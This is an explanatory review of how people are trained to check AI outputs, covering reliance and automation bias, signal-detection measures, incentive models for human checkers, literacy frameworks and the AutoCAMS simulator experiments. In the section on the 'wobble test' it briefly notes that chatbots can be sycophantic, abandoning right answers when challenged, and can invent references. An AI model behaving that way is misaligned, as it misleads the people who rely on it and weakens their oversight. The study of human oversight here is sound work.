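# Training people to judge AI outputs: methods, professional duties and evidence

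## Judging an AI output: terms, measures and what training could change

People who work with AI systems have to decide which outputs to accept. For example, a lawyer might review a draft written by a chatbot, or a radiologist might check the part of an image that a program has marked. Legislators and professional bodies rely on these people to catch the system's mistakes, and employers and universities run courses to make them better at it. Whether such courses work is an open question. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists training among the ways to improve human overseers and describes the benefits of such measures as inconsistent.

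An AI output can be wrong for a particular patient even if every sentence in it is true as a general statement. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, describes a hypothetical patient who has HIV and a cryptococcal infection, a fungal disease that commonly reaches the brain. The doctor defers to a language model and starts antiretroviral drugs too early. Prompt treatment is right for most people with HIV, and a doctor who looked it up would find that advice confirmed. It is dangerous for this patient because, when the fungus has reached the brain, a quickly recovering immune system can set off severe inflammation there, so doctors delay the drugs for some weeks. If the patient's file records the infection, an output that recommends prompt treatment is wrong.

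In *One Patient, Many Contexts*, Li, Reis and colleagues (2025) call an output a contextual error when it looks reasonable but misses something particular to the patient or the setting. They give two common causes: the model is used in a different hospital or population from the one it was trained on, or its training material (general medical literature, benchmark questions) leaves out most of the complications of real care. Sometimes the model overlooks a fact it was given. *LiveMedBench* (2026), a test for medical language models, has an error category for answers that ignore the history, vital signs or lab results in the prompt.

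Giving a model more context reduces such errors but does not eliminate them. In *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (2026), all seven language models improved when they received the fullest account of the task, yet the best still erred in 39% of its responses. Roughly a third of the errors came from misreading the patient's situation, for instance by moving to a step too early. The newest model tested was GPT-4.1, and another language model did the grading, so the 39% is not a reliable figure for current systems. The kind of error matters more for training than the error rate, because looking up the claim does not expose this kind of mistake. The person has to compare the output with the case, and often only they know the relevant fact, because nobody typed it into the prompt.

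Judging whether an output is right is a different task from judging whether a machine made it. Courses on spotting deepfakes or machine-written essays teach people to work out where content came from. Someone who has just asked a chatbot a question already knows that, and needs to decide whether to act on the answer. Machines and human experts can both be right or wrong, so there is little reason to expect that practice at identifying machine-made content will help people judge whether an answer is correct.

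### Reliance, bias and complacency

A user asks an AI system for an output and decides what to do with it. An operator's job is to supervise an automated or AI system and step in when it fails. "Operator" here does not mean the company that deploys the system. *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision* quotes Bainbridge, an early analyst of automation, who saw monitoring the system and taking over from it as the two general kinds of task left for an operator.

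Over-reliance is accepting a wrong output, and under-reliance is rejecting a right one. A person shows appropriate reliance by accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones because they can tell them apart. The requirement that they can tell them apart comes from earlier work, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) discusses in a review of 22 experiments. It matters because someone who accepts everything from a system that is right 95% of the time will make correct decisions 95% of the time without judging any of the outputs. Reliance also differs from trust, which is an attitude that researchers usually measure with questionnaires. Raees and Papangelis conclude that high trust does not show whether a person relied on the right outputs.

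Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated recommendation instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself. It leads to two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong recommendation, as the doctor did with the antiretroviral drugs. *Black Box Warning* cites a real example in which clinicians accepted a machine's mistaken diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases; in 10%, the mistake led to unnecessary drugs. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system gave no alert, as when a radiologist overlooks a tumour that the software did not mark.

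Complacency is checking a system less than the task requires. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which presents a questionnaire for measuring people's proneness to complacency, reports general agreement on a narrower definition that also requires the poor monitoring to lead to a failure. Dropping that condition is more useful, because a user who accepts an output without enough checking is complacent even if the output happens to be correct. Complacency and automation bias often occur together, and Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review treated them as overlapping results of how people allocate their attention.

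### What an experiment has to count

To test whether people catch errors, researchers need to know where the errors are, and the surest way is to plant them. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial in which 44 physicians worked through six invented cases with access to ChatGPT, and the researchers inserted serious errors into the suggestions shown to one group. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a mammography experiment in which 27 radiologists received 40 suggestions, 12 of them wrong.

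Researchers who plant errors in AI outputs can measure both over-reliance, the share of wrong outputs that people accept, and under-reliance, the share of right outputs that they reject. An experiment needs both rates, since a person who rejects everything never over-relies, even though they also reject every right output. Many experiments don't report both. Raees and Papangelis found a measure of over-reliance in 13 of the 22 studies they reviewed and a measure of under-reliance in 8, though some studies measured similar things in other ways.

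Eight studies in the same review reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often they switched their answer after seeing its advice. These rates are easy to collect, but they are almost useless for measuring judgement. If a system is right in 80 cases out of 100 and a person accepts 80 of its outputs, the agreement rate is 80%. That person may have accepted all 80 right outputs and made no mistakes, or accepted all 20 wrong outputs and rejected 20 right ones, making 40 mistakes.

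A second defect of agreement as a measure of reliance is that people often agree with a machine because they had already reached the same answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) states that nobody can infer reliance when a person's first decision matches the advice. Researchers therefore tend to use a two-step procedure, as 20 of the 22 studies in the review did, in which the participant answers alone, sees the advice, and answers again. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) is typical in measuring appropriate reliance only in cases of initial disagreement. Researchers calculate two rates from these cases. The first is how often people who were wrong switched to the AI's right answer, and the second is how often people who were right kept their answer despite wrong advice. If a participant was wrong while the AI was right in 30 cases, and switched in 18 of them, the first rate is 60%.

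Participants who have to answer first have already done the thinking that automation bias would have led them to skip, so the experiment may overstate how well they judge AI output. The procedure also differs from some uses of AI, since people who ask a chatbot for a draft seldom have one of their own to compare it with. Where no first answers exist, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses a control group. It compares the average decisions of people who had no AI with those of people who received its advice, and expresses the observed shift as a share of the largest possible shift. This gives acceptance rates for a group, but not for an individual.

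Another reason for caution about this literature is that 20 of the 22 experiments Raees and Papangelis reviewed used lay people or crowd workers, often on tasks in which they had no expertise and nothing at stake.

### Telling errors apart, or just doubting more

If people reject more wrong outputs after a course, they may have become better at recognising errors or just more willing to reject any output. Signal detection theory is a standard way to separate the two. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) proposed it as a framework for people who oversee AI in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*.

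The theory assumes that each output gives the person some impression of wrongness. Wrong outputs give a stronger impression on average, but the two sets overlap, so the person has to settle on a threshold and reject whatever exceeds it. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold: how much suspicion the person needs before rejecting. If a wrong output is the signal and rejection is the response, a hit is a wrong output rejected and a false alarm is a right output rejected. Then:

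d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −0.5 [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(10%) is −1.28. A person with a high c is reluctant to reject outputs. For convenience, the formulas assume that both sets of impressions follow normal curves of equal width, which may not hold in practice. Studies also differ in what they count as a hit. *Beyond AI advice* counts accepting correct advice as a hit, which leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of c.

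An invented example shows why the distinction matters. An AI system produces 100 outputs, of which 20 are wrong. Before training, a person rejects half of the wrong outputs and a tenth of the right ones (false alarms). One course only makes the person more suspicious. Another improves their ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones without changing the number of false alarms. The last row adds a person who accepts every output.

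| | Wrong outputs rejected | Right outputs rejected | d′ | c | Mistaken decisions | Outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 10% | 1.28 | 0.64 | 10 + 8 = 18 | 82 |
| After training in suspicion | 68% | 21% | 1.27 | 0.17 | 6.4 + 16.8 ≈ 23 | 70 |
| After training in discernment | 76% | 10% | 2.00 | 0.28 | 4.7 + 8 ≈ 13 | 77 |
| Accepting everything | 0% | 0% | undefined | undefined | 20 + 0 = 20 | 100 |

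(The criterion falls in the third row although false alarms do not change, because c is counted from the midpoint between the two averages, and the midpoint moves when they draw apart.)

After the course in suspicion, the person makes more mistakes than before, and more than someone who never checks. Yet the course would look successful in an experiment that measured only responses to planted errors, since acceptance of wrong outputs fell from 50% to 32%. Measuring only agreement with the AI wouldn't distinguish the two courses either, because both lower it. Measuring acceptance of wrong outputs and acceptance of correct ones separately shows what effect each course had. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) similarly distinguishes how often a person follows the AI from how well they differentiate the cases, and separates the losses from each.

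Adding up mistakes treats needless rejections and acceptances of wrong outputs as equally bad, which they seldom are. A person who wrongly rejects an output and then does the task well loses only time, but accepting a wrong output can do far more harm. In the example, the course in suspicion prevents 3.6 acceptances of wrong outputs and adds 8.8 needless rejections, so it is worthwhile once a missed error does about two and a half times as much harm as a needless rejection. That condition may be easy to meet in a hospital, but it fails when the person does the task worse than the machine, because a needless rejection then replaces a right answer with a wrong one. Whether training that makes people more doubtful is worthwhile therefore depends on what they do after they reject an output.

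### The cost of checking

Sensitivity also depends on how hard a person looks. Someone who opens each case cited in a legal draft can tell good citations from bad ones much better than someone who only glances at the draft, but checking every case takes an afternoon. Raees and Papangelis note that people weigh the benefit of thinking hard against the effort it takes, and are less likely to over-rely on AI when a mistake would embarrass them in front of a boss than when they are sorting tweets by mood.

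As a rule of thumb, a person will check an output when the chance of an error, multiplied by the trouble it would cause them, exceeds the effort of checking. If a check takes five minutes and a missed error takes an hour to fix, then checking saves 12 minutes on average when one output in five is wrong, three minutes when one in twenty is wrong, and 36 seconds when one in a hundred is wrong. Checking therefore saves time overall only if more than one output in twelve is wrong, assuming that a check finds every error. For a person who finds only half of them, the threshold is one in six, so poor skill weakens the motive to check as well as the result.

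A user who stops checking a system that errs once in a hundred times may be making reasonable use of their time rather than being lazy. The problem arises when errors harm someone else, such as a patient or a client, and the user considers only the consequences for themselves. The effort of checking also varies. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, reports that users defer more as an output becomes harder to corroborate independently.

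People also usually don't know how likely an error is. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models how workers' misperception of an AI's abilities affects their effort, and therefore whether a better system improves joint results. It also cites a theoretical result by De Véricourt and Gurkan that people supervising a machine may never learn whether it outperforms them, partly because they explore too little. A user who has stopped checking learns of few of the errors that would have given them reason to start again.

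An employer can try to make up the difference with pay, but keeping a human checker attentive costs more as the AI improves. Wharton professors Bastani and Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) extends the result. In its model, the AI errs with probability p, and a worker who chooses effort e corrects an AI error with probability q(e). The final output is right with probability 1 − p(1 − q(e)). The employer sees only whether outputs are right and pays accordingly, so effort earns the worker something only in the fraction p of cases where the AI has failed.

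In Yin and colleagues' illustration, q(e) = e and effort costs the worker e²/2, so a worker paid R for each correct output will choose effort e = Rp, where p is the AI's error rate. To have the worker correct half of the AI's errors, the employer must set R at 2.5 when a fifth of outputs are wrong and at 50 when one in a hundred is. The effort costs the worker 0.125 in both cases, so the reward per output rises from 20 times the cost of the effort to 400 times. More generally, Yin and colleagues prove that the expected payment under linear pay must grow at least in proportion to 1/p, and that any payment based only on accuracy must grow without limit as p approaches zero.

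Their remedy is to plant errors and pay a bonus for each one that the worker corrects. If the employer plants errors in 5% of tasks and pays 10 for each correction, a worker who values money in proportion to its amount will again choose e = 0.5, however reliable the AI becomes. The bonuses cost an average of 0.25 per task. Real workers, unlike the worker in these theorems, are not perfectly rational and do not know p, but the direction of the incentive is the same. A warning in a training session does not change the worker's pay-off from each check.

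Better systems do not necessarily reduce total harm either. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where losses are high, describes a review agency whose error rate halves while AI-assisted development triples the number of applications, so harmful approvals rise by half.

### When errors are rare

Even people who want to check outputs and have the time do worse when errors are rare. The untrained person in the example rejects 50% of wrong outputs and 10% of right ones. If 200 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, they reject 100 wrong outputs and 80 right ones, so more than half of their rejections are justified. If only 10 are wrong, they reject 5 wrong outputs and 99 right ones. Staying skeptical is hard when about 19 in 20 rejections are mistaken, and people do not manage it.

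Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found it among annotators labelling items for AI systems, who missed a larger share of targets and raised fewer false alarms as targets became rarer. In one of its studies, annotators missed more than half of the targets when targets made up 10% of the items. This combination of more misses and fewer false alarms means that the annotators' criterion rose, whether or not their sensitivity changed. They needed a stronger impression before they reported a target. Combining several people's judgements usually reduced the misses, but not in the 10% condition, because when individuals are more likely than not to miss a target, a majority vote is even more likely to miss it.

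Time on the task can separately reduce sensitivity. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, a review of how pilots and other operators lose touch with automated systems, cites vigilance research suggesting that people become less able to discriminate infrequent, unpredictable signals the longer they watch. The review adds that operators of systems that fail once in ten million hours come to underestimate the possibility of failure. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the task by hand.

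Experiments with planted errors need enough errors to measure detection. One with 12 wrong suggestions out of 40 has an error rate of 30%, far above what anyone would tolerate in a working product. If people miss more errors when errors are rare, such experiments probably overstate the share that the same people would catch in ordinary work. *Flow-by-Flow* concludes that verifying highly accurate output can take more effort than verifying poor output, because the few errors left are the ones inspectors tend to miss.

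### What training could change

A course can change people's opinion of an AI system without changing how they use it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) sorts earlier studies by whether they looked at scepticism, verification or reliance. These can change separately. A person can leave a class more sceptical but check outputs no more often, or check an output and still accept the error. It therefore helps to specify which of four possible targets the training is meant to act on.

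When most people think of training, they think first of learning about the system. AI literacy means knowing how AI systems work and fail, and being able to use and evaluate them. It helps people decide what to check. If users know that a system's errors cluster in, say, drug interactions, they can check those outputs, whereas knowing only that it errs in 2% of cases leaves them to check everything or nothing. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a partly AI-written summary of Bastani and Cachon's work, makes the same case to managers by arguing that oversight costs less when people can tell in advance where the AI is likely to fail. Knowledge of where a system fails goes out of date with each new model.

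Skill at the task itself limits sensitivity. A doctor who has never learned why cryptococcal infection delays HIV treatment will not catch the error in the opening example, however much they know about language models. People also lose skill when the AI does the work. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models a workforce that learns from the AI's failures and forgets when it is not practising. The share of cases that people must work themselves to keep their skill constant is γ/(φπ + γ), where π is the AI's failure rate, φ the speed of learning and γ the speed of forgetting. With φ and γ equal, the share is 83% when the AI fails in a fifth of cases and 99% when it fails in one in a hundred. These figures come from a theoretical model and depend on what it assumes about learning. If people learned as much from checking a correct output as from diagnosing a failure, the required share would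 no longer rise with the AI's reliability. It would therefore help those designing training to know whether people can learn from checking correct outputs.

Habit determines whether people use the skill at all. Surveys can measure how often people say they check, but what prompts them to check matters as much. Some users in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) said they verify a result when it looks suspicious, a rule that misses errors that look fine. Even large errors don't reliably prompt people to step in. In *Putting a human in the loop*, people monitoring an algorithm's predictions adjusted 64% of those with smaller errors and 60% of those with the largest. A habit such as reading the patient's file before the chatbot's answer does not depend on suspicion. Failure exposure, in which trainees meet real or planted errors of the system and are told about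 them, is one way of trying to build such habits, since it gives trainees the experience of having missed an error.

Motivation is the hardest of the four to change through training. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists deficits in motivation, attention and training as reasons why overseers fail to notice the cues in front of them. A course can describe what an error would do to a patient, which may make a person care more about catching it. But the employer decides how much time there is for each case. Accountability, the expectation of having to justify one's decision to someone who can reward or punish, also comes from outside the course. It can make the user bear some of the loss that would otherwise fall on other people.

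## What training programmes teach

Most AI training tries to teach people how the systems work and how to get good results from them. It usually gives lower priority to checking those results. Governments and international bodies publish competence frameworks that list the skills courses should cover. These frameworks are the easiest place to see what a competent user should be able to do.

### School and adult frameworks

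The OECD and the European Commission launched the final version of their AI literacy framework for schools on 18 June 2026. Rowe (2026), in *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI*, reports that more than 2,000 people from over 100 countries commented on the 2025 draft. One of the framework's 19 competences is very close to appropriate reliance: "Evaluate whether AI outputs should be accepted, revised or rejected."

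The online version, the *Interactive AILit Framework*, sets out three levels of this competence with a classroom exercise for each. At the basic level, pupils compare an AI tool's solution to a maths problem with the method their teacher has taught them. At the intermediate level, they plan a day out for a tourist in their hometown. The teacher gives them an AI system's restaurant recommendations, which they check against other sources for anything outdated or invented. They then decide from their own experience whether a visitor would like the places. Advanced pupils receive several AI interpretations of a historical event, check them against primary or secondary sources and argue for the one they would put in a report.

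The restaurant exercise is the most useful of these because pupils have to check both the facts about a restaurant and whether it suits the visitor. A steakhouse can be open and have excellent reviews but still be a bad recommendation for a vegetarian, and pupils who only look it up will miss that. The exercise works because pupils know their own town, an advantage many chatbot users don't have.

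UNESCO published two frameworks in 2024, one for students and one for teachers. The student framework has 12 competences, ranging from the ethics of AI to the design of AI systems.

In February, the U.S. Department of Labor (2026) issued voluntary guidance for American workers. "Evaluate AI Outputs" is one of its five content areas, alongside understanding AI, exploring its uses, directing it and using it responsibly. The department wants workers to treat AI as "a support tool but not a final authority." It divides evaluation into five parts: cross-checking facts against trusted sources, judging whether the output is complete and clear, looking for missing steps or faulty assumptions, asking whether the output serves the purpose of the task, and applying one's own expertise. A worker who did not understand the job could do only the cross-checking.

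England's Department for Education revised its *Essential digital skills standards* (2026) in July. They set out five levels, from adults who have never used a device to confident everyday users. At the third level, adults learn to compare sources, including AI-generated content, and to "spot obvious signs of unreliable information." This is a modest requirement, since a fluent chatbot answer can be wrong without any obvious sign. At the top level, adults learn to use AI to explore solutions to everyday problems and to evaluate how reliable and relevant its suggestions are, while remaining responsible for the outcome.

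The same standards include a skill that could encourage over-reliance. Adults at the fourth level learn to use AI tools to simplify a contract's terms and conditions and find the key information before agreeing to it. The skill statement does not mention checking the summary against the contract, and a reader who relies on the summary alone would miss a cancellation fee that it left out. Belshaw, in *UK digital skills standards*, complains more generally that the standards are about a decade out of date.

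A similar gap exists in the work of FutureDotNow, a coalition of British organisations that campaigns on digital skills. Its *Embedding AI into the Essential Digital Skills Framework* names four AI skills that every worker needs, including critically evaluating AI-generated content. But none of the 25 tasks in FutureDotNow's list of digital tasks for work is checking whether an AI output is correct. The closest is writing prompts while understanding that AI complements human judgement rather than replacing it. Several other tasks involve spotting AI-powered scams, where the difficulty is identifying who or what is behind a message.

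The frameworks broadly agree that people should evaluate outputs, but they give much less detail on how to do it. The instruction to "evaluate the output" doesn't help a beginner much, because it doesn't explain what to check or how.

### Methods of teaching people to check

Many courses start by explaining how language models produce text. A model builds its answer a fragment at a time, choosing each fragment from those likely to follow the text so far. A likely continuation is often true, but this step doesn't check whether it is. For example, references have a predictable form (surnames, a year, a journal), so a model can produce a convincing one for an article that does not exist. Chatbots that search the web have real pages to cite, though they can still misreport what is on them.

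Rose Luckin, who runs the education research company EDUCATE Ventures Research, thinks training should start by explaining that a language model generates plausible text and does not check facts. In ITPro's *What are the minimum skills for AI use?*, she recalls a training session that spent 45 minutes on writing prompts and never covered what a language model does. She argues that people evaluate outputs far better once they understand this. That may be true, but it is a trainer's judgement, not an experimental result. There is also reason to doubt it, because the explanation applies equally to right and wrong outputs, so by itself it could lower people's criterion without improving their sensitivity. Sensitivity should improve only if the lesson also covers where errors tend to occur, such as in references or recent events.

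#### Looking things up

Lateral reading, the best-known method of checking against outside sources, predates chatbots. In *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* (2019), Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew watched historians, Stanford undergraduates and professional fact-checkers judge unfamiliar websites. The historians and students tended to stay on a page and study it, while the fact-checkers soon left and opened new tabs to find out who was behind the site. The fact-checkers reached better conclusions in less time.

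Wineburg and colleagues then tested whether schools could teach this. In *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (2022), teachers in an American school district gave six 50-minute lessons in high-school government classes. The 271 students who took the lessons became better at judging the credibility of online content than 228 students in comparable classes without them. This is decent evidence that a short course can teach a checking skill, because the researchers measured students' performance rather than their confidence. It is weaker evidence about judging AI outputs, because the lessons concerned websites and the students knew they were supposed to be judging them.

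Lateral reading also has to change when the source is a chatbot. A website usually has one publisher, so a reader can learn a lot about its reliability by finding out who that is. A chatbot's answer may contain a dozen claims of varying quality, and knowing which company made the chatbot does not help the reader judge any of them. The user has to look up each claim, or at least those that would do harm if wrong. This takes much longer, and the effort of checking strongly affects whether people do it.

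Luckin recommends a quicker check she calls the "wobble test," in which the user asks the chatbot for its sources, challenges details and sees whether the answer stays consistent. But the user is still relying on the same system. A chatbot that tends to agree with people may abandon a right answer when challenged, and another may defend a wrong one. J.P. Gownder, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, lists this tendency to agree, known as sycophancy, among the risks of AI in the same ITPro article. Luckin also suggests checking that references lead to real documents, which is sounder. It catches invented references, though the user still has to read the document to find out whether it supports the claim.

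#### Answering first

Some exercises have people form their own answer before they see the AI's. In the *Interactive AILit Framework*, pupils brainstorm alone, then compare their ideas with the AI's and discuss how the suggestions affected them. In another exercise, they design a model garden and compare the AI's dimensions with their own calculations.

In this method, the user works out an answer, reads the AI's, lists the differences, and finds out which answer is right about each. The differences show the user where to look for mistakes. But the method doesn't reveal mistakes that the user and the AI share, and it takes up much of the time that the AI was supposed to save. In a quicker version, before reading the output, the user writes down only the facts that should decide the case.

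*Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026) describes a classroom exercise in which students wrote an argumentative essay on whether using AI changes what it means to learn. They used no search engines or reference material, and turned to a chatbot only when they considered the essay ready. They were told to treat the chatbot as a thinking partner and not to defer to its suggestions. Students in both conditions of the experiment wrote first, so comparing the two groups cannot show what writing first contributed.

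#### Checklists and written reasons

A checklist breaks "evaluate the output" into smaller questions. The five parts of evaluation in the American guidance would work as one: are the facts right, is anything missing, does the reasoning hold, does the output serve its purpose, and what do I know that the AI doesn't? With a checklist, people ask these questions even when nothing looks suspicious, but they may tick the boxes without checking the output.

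Making people write down their reasons is one protection against that. In *What does it mean to use AI critically?* (2026), 44 students at two American universities used a chatbot for a course project. For each suggestion, they had to choose "Accept" or "Adapt" and explain why, including the criteria they used. A teacher can then spot and discuss a weak reason for accepting an answer, even when the answer is right. The lack of a "Reject" option is odd, because students should be able to discard a suggestion they think is worthless. Practice in adapting suggestions may also teach people that every output contains something worth keeping.

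#### Practising on errors and discussing cases

Luckin wants courses to use real examples of failure, on tasks the learner cares about. A trainer can also plant errors. The trainer takes a case with a known answer, adds an error to the AI's output, and asks the trainee whether to accept it. The trainer then reveals the error, and the two of them work out why the trainee caught or missed it. The set also needs plenty of correct outputs, because otherwise a trainee could get full marks by rejecting everything.

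The U.S. Department of Labor recommends training methods such as live feedback, exercises of increasing difficulty and side-by-side comparisons of AI work with human work. It does not list planted errors among its examples.

Case discussion is the oldest of these methods, and professions used it long before AI. A supervisor and a group of trainees go through a case, and each person has to defend a decision to the others. In the school framework's simple version, a teacher calls out everyday tasks, and pupils walk to a corner of the room labelled "AI Only", "AI-Supported", "Human Only" or "Not Sure". They defend their choice and change corners if someone persuades them. For workplaces, Holly Chate of FutureDotNow suggests adding ten minutes to a weekly meeting for tips and questions about AI, and giving a few "digital champions" extra training so they can help their colleagues. Either could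 become a case discussion if people brought an AI output that had fooled them.

### One flawed answer, checked in seven ways

An invented example makes the methods easier to compare. A council officer asks a chatbot whether a resident can get a home-repair grant. Under the council's rules, households with an income below £30,000 can claim 40% of a repair's cost. They must apply by 30 April and before the work starts. The resident earns £26,000 and has a quote of £9,000 for a new roof. According to a note in her file, the roofers started on Monday, but the officer did not include this in the prompt.

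The chatbot answers that she qualifies because her income is below £30,000, that she will receive £4,500, that the deadline is 31 March, and that guidance note 14 has the details. She does not qualify, because the work has started, and even if she did, the grant would be £3,600, which is 40% of £9,000. The deadline is last year's, and there is no guidance note 14.

| Method | Invented guidance note | Old deadline | Wrong amount | Work already started | Knowledge it relies on |
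|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing how models fail | Suspects it | Suspects it | May suspect it | Misses it | AI |
| Looking up each claim | Catches it | Catches it | Catches it if the officer redoes the sum | Catches it only if the officer reads the full rules and the file | Where to find the rules |
| Pressing the chatbot | May catch it | May catch it | Probably catches it | Misses it | AI |
| Answering first | May catch it | Catches it | Catches it | Catches it if the officer reads the file | The grant rules |
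| Checklist | Catches it if there is an item on references | Catches it if there is an item on dates | Catches it if there is an item on sums | Catches it if the officer knows that the start date matters | Partly the grant rules |
| Practice on planted errors | Depends on the practice | Depends on the practice | Depends on the practice | Catches it if the practice included facts missing from the prompt | The grant rules |
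| Case discussion | May catch it | May catch it | May catch it | Catches it if someone knows the rule and the file | The grant rules |

The entries are judgements about a made-up case, not measurements. The column on the start of the work matters most, because if the officer corrects the note, the date and the amount and sends the letter, it will still promise the resident money she cannot have. Looking up each claim may not help, because the chatbot made no claim about when the work started.

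To catch the mistake, someone has to know both that the start date matters and that the roofers have arrived. A checklist could usefully include the question "What about this person would change the answer?", but an officer who doesn't know the rule will read the note about the roofers without realising that it affects the answer.

Explaining how models work, checking references and questioning the chatbot further suit a general audience because they require hardly any knowledge of the subject. Answering before seeing the AI's output, practising on realistic errors and discussing cases only work well for people who know the job or are learning it. This is probably why frameworks for the whole population concentrate on AI itself, since one course cannot teach grant rules to council officers and drug interactions to nurses. The U.S. Department of Labor's sensible solution is to put AI lessons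 inside apprenticeships and other vocational training, using the tasks of each occupation.

### A course for university teachers

*Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* (2026) describes in unusual detail a professional course called AI for Learning and what came after it. The course trained 87 higher education teachers, who worked through it online in their own time. Its three objectives were recognising what AI can and cannot do, along with the ethical considerations; writing prompts; and evaluating the responses.

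For the main assignment, each participant used Playlab, a platform that requires no programming, to build a chatbot for their own teaching, and then tested it. Some chose to release theirs for others to use. This exercise is more demanding than a multiple-choice quiz because participants had to decide what a good answer would look like in their own subject, drawing on expertise they already had.

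The researchers analysed more than 17,000 chatbot messages and found that the educators' testing did not match the way end users behaved. One possible reason is that people who test a chatbot they built tend to ask the questions they had in mind when they built it, while a student may ask something vaguer or paste in the whole assignment. A teacher can therefore evaluate every test response correctly and still release a chatbot that gives bad answers. The same problem would affect any course in which trainees choose the outputs they practise on. Trainers could avoid it by taking examples from records of real use.

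Some professionals also have to teach these skills to others. The American Library Association's *AI Competencies for Academic Library Workers* says that students and communities increasingly turn to library staff to learn how to evaluate AI tools. It adds that AI literacy should not oblige anyone to use those tools for every purpose.

### Courses from companies that sell AI

Technology companies provide much of the training available to the public. In January 2026, the British government launched AI Skills Boost, a set of free online courses whose developers include Accenture, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The programme is part of a plan to train 10 million workers by 2030. Skills England, a government agency, assessed the courses against its own benchmark. Smith (2026), in *AI Skills Boost*, lists four of the benchmark's skills: understanding the risks and consequences of AI, writing prompts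 and adjusting settings, reading simple AI dashboards, and automating routine tasks.

Three of those four are about using the tools more. Checking an output may come under risks and consequences, but Smith, who chairs Skills England, does not mention it separately. Google, IBM and Microsoft sell AI products, and Accenture sells advice on adopting them, so all four companies benefit when people use AI for more of their work. Their courses can still be good, and a company also has reason to keep its customers from making expensive mistakes with its products. But it has little reason to teach people that checking an output can take longer than doing the task, so a government that relies on free courses from vendors should check whether they teach this.

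American policy takes a similar approach. The U.S. Department of Labor intends to work with the companies that signed a White House pledge to provide free AI education. The school framework differs in that Rowe describes deciding not to use AI as something pupils should learn.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbots, has published an AI Fluency Framework that gives evaluation a more prominent place. Its four parts, roughly defined, are Delegation (deciding what to hand over to the AI), Description (telling it what is wanted), Discernment (judging what comes back) and Diligence (taking responsibility for how the AI is used).

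### What programmes measure

Few of these programmes measure whether people check AI outputs more, or better, after the course. Anyone who completes an AI Skills Boost course that meets the benchmark receives a digital badge, which Smith says confirms that they have learned all the foundation skills. The badge shows employers that an applicant finished a course, but not whether the applicant opens the references in an AI-written report.

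Course evaluations often measure something other than how well students check AI outputs. *Learning to Use AI for Learning* (2025) studied a lesson on chatbots with 111 students in six secondary classrooms in East Asia. It measured their ability to write prompts, which an AI system graded, and their confidence in using AI for future learning. Confidence is a particularly poor measure of judgement. Students who become more confident may check less, and if the lesson taught them no new way of finding errors, they will then catch fewer.

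*Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* identifies the same gap in teacher training, which lacks evidence of what educators do with AI after a course. In one exception, *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), researchers observed how pupils used a chatbot in science exercises after a short workshop. Gownder describes most employers' training as "one-and-done", and employers who never return to the subject have no occasion to see what changed.

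PISA, the OECD's international study of 15-year-olds, will assess media and AI literacy for the first time in 2029, according to KI-Campus' *AI Literacy Framework published by OECD and the European Commission* (2026). Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announced in March 2026 that it would take over the Essential Digital Skills Framework and establish a national measure of skill levels, according to FutureDotNow. Both measures could replace self-assessments with scores. However, pupils in an exam know they are expected to evaluate an AI answer, while people reading a chatbot's answer at work get no such prompt.

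Employers can observe ordinary behaviour more easily because they see the work. *Action Map*, a planning document for workplace training that uses Anthropic's four headings, suggests one suitable target, a percentage reduction in the outputs that staff use without verifying them. To measure this, an employer would need a record of which outputs staff had checked. It would also need to plant errors or audit a sample of the work to find out how many mistakes those checks missed.

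## Experiments on practising with a system's errors

Psychologists who study automation can measure whether training helps people catch more errors by using a simulator, where they control when the system fails and record how people respond. Their experiments directly test the effect of exposing people to a system's failures, but most concern alarms and diagnoses from conventional software, so they are indirect evidence about chatbots.

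### The AutoCAMS simulation

Dietrich Manzey's group at the Berlin Institute of Technology ran several of these experiments on AutoCAMS, a computer simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. Its five subsystems keep cabin conditions such as oxygen and pressure within safe limits. They normally run by themselves, but occasionally a valve leaks or a sensor breaks, and the operator has to find the fault and order the right repair.

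When an automated aid called AFIRA detects a fault, it raises an alarm and displays a diagnosis. Most versions also list what the operator should do, and the most automated version carries out the repair once the operator confirms. A repair takes 60 seconds and works only if the diagnosis was right.

The operator can check AFIRA against the system's own readings. Each reading appears only when the operator clicks on it and disappears after ten seconds, so the log shows which readings a person looked at before accepting a diagnosis. In experiments on AI advice, researchers often have to guess this. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, explain that two to four readings are enough to verify most diagnoses. Operators must fit this checking around recording the carbon dioxide level every minute and clicking on an icon that appears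 at random.

AFIRA can fail by raising no alarm, which invites omission errors, or by giving a wrong diagnosis, which invites commission errors.

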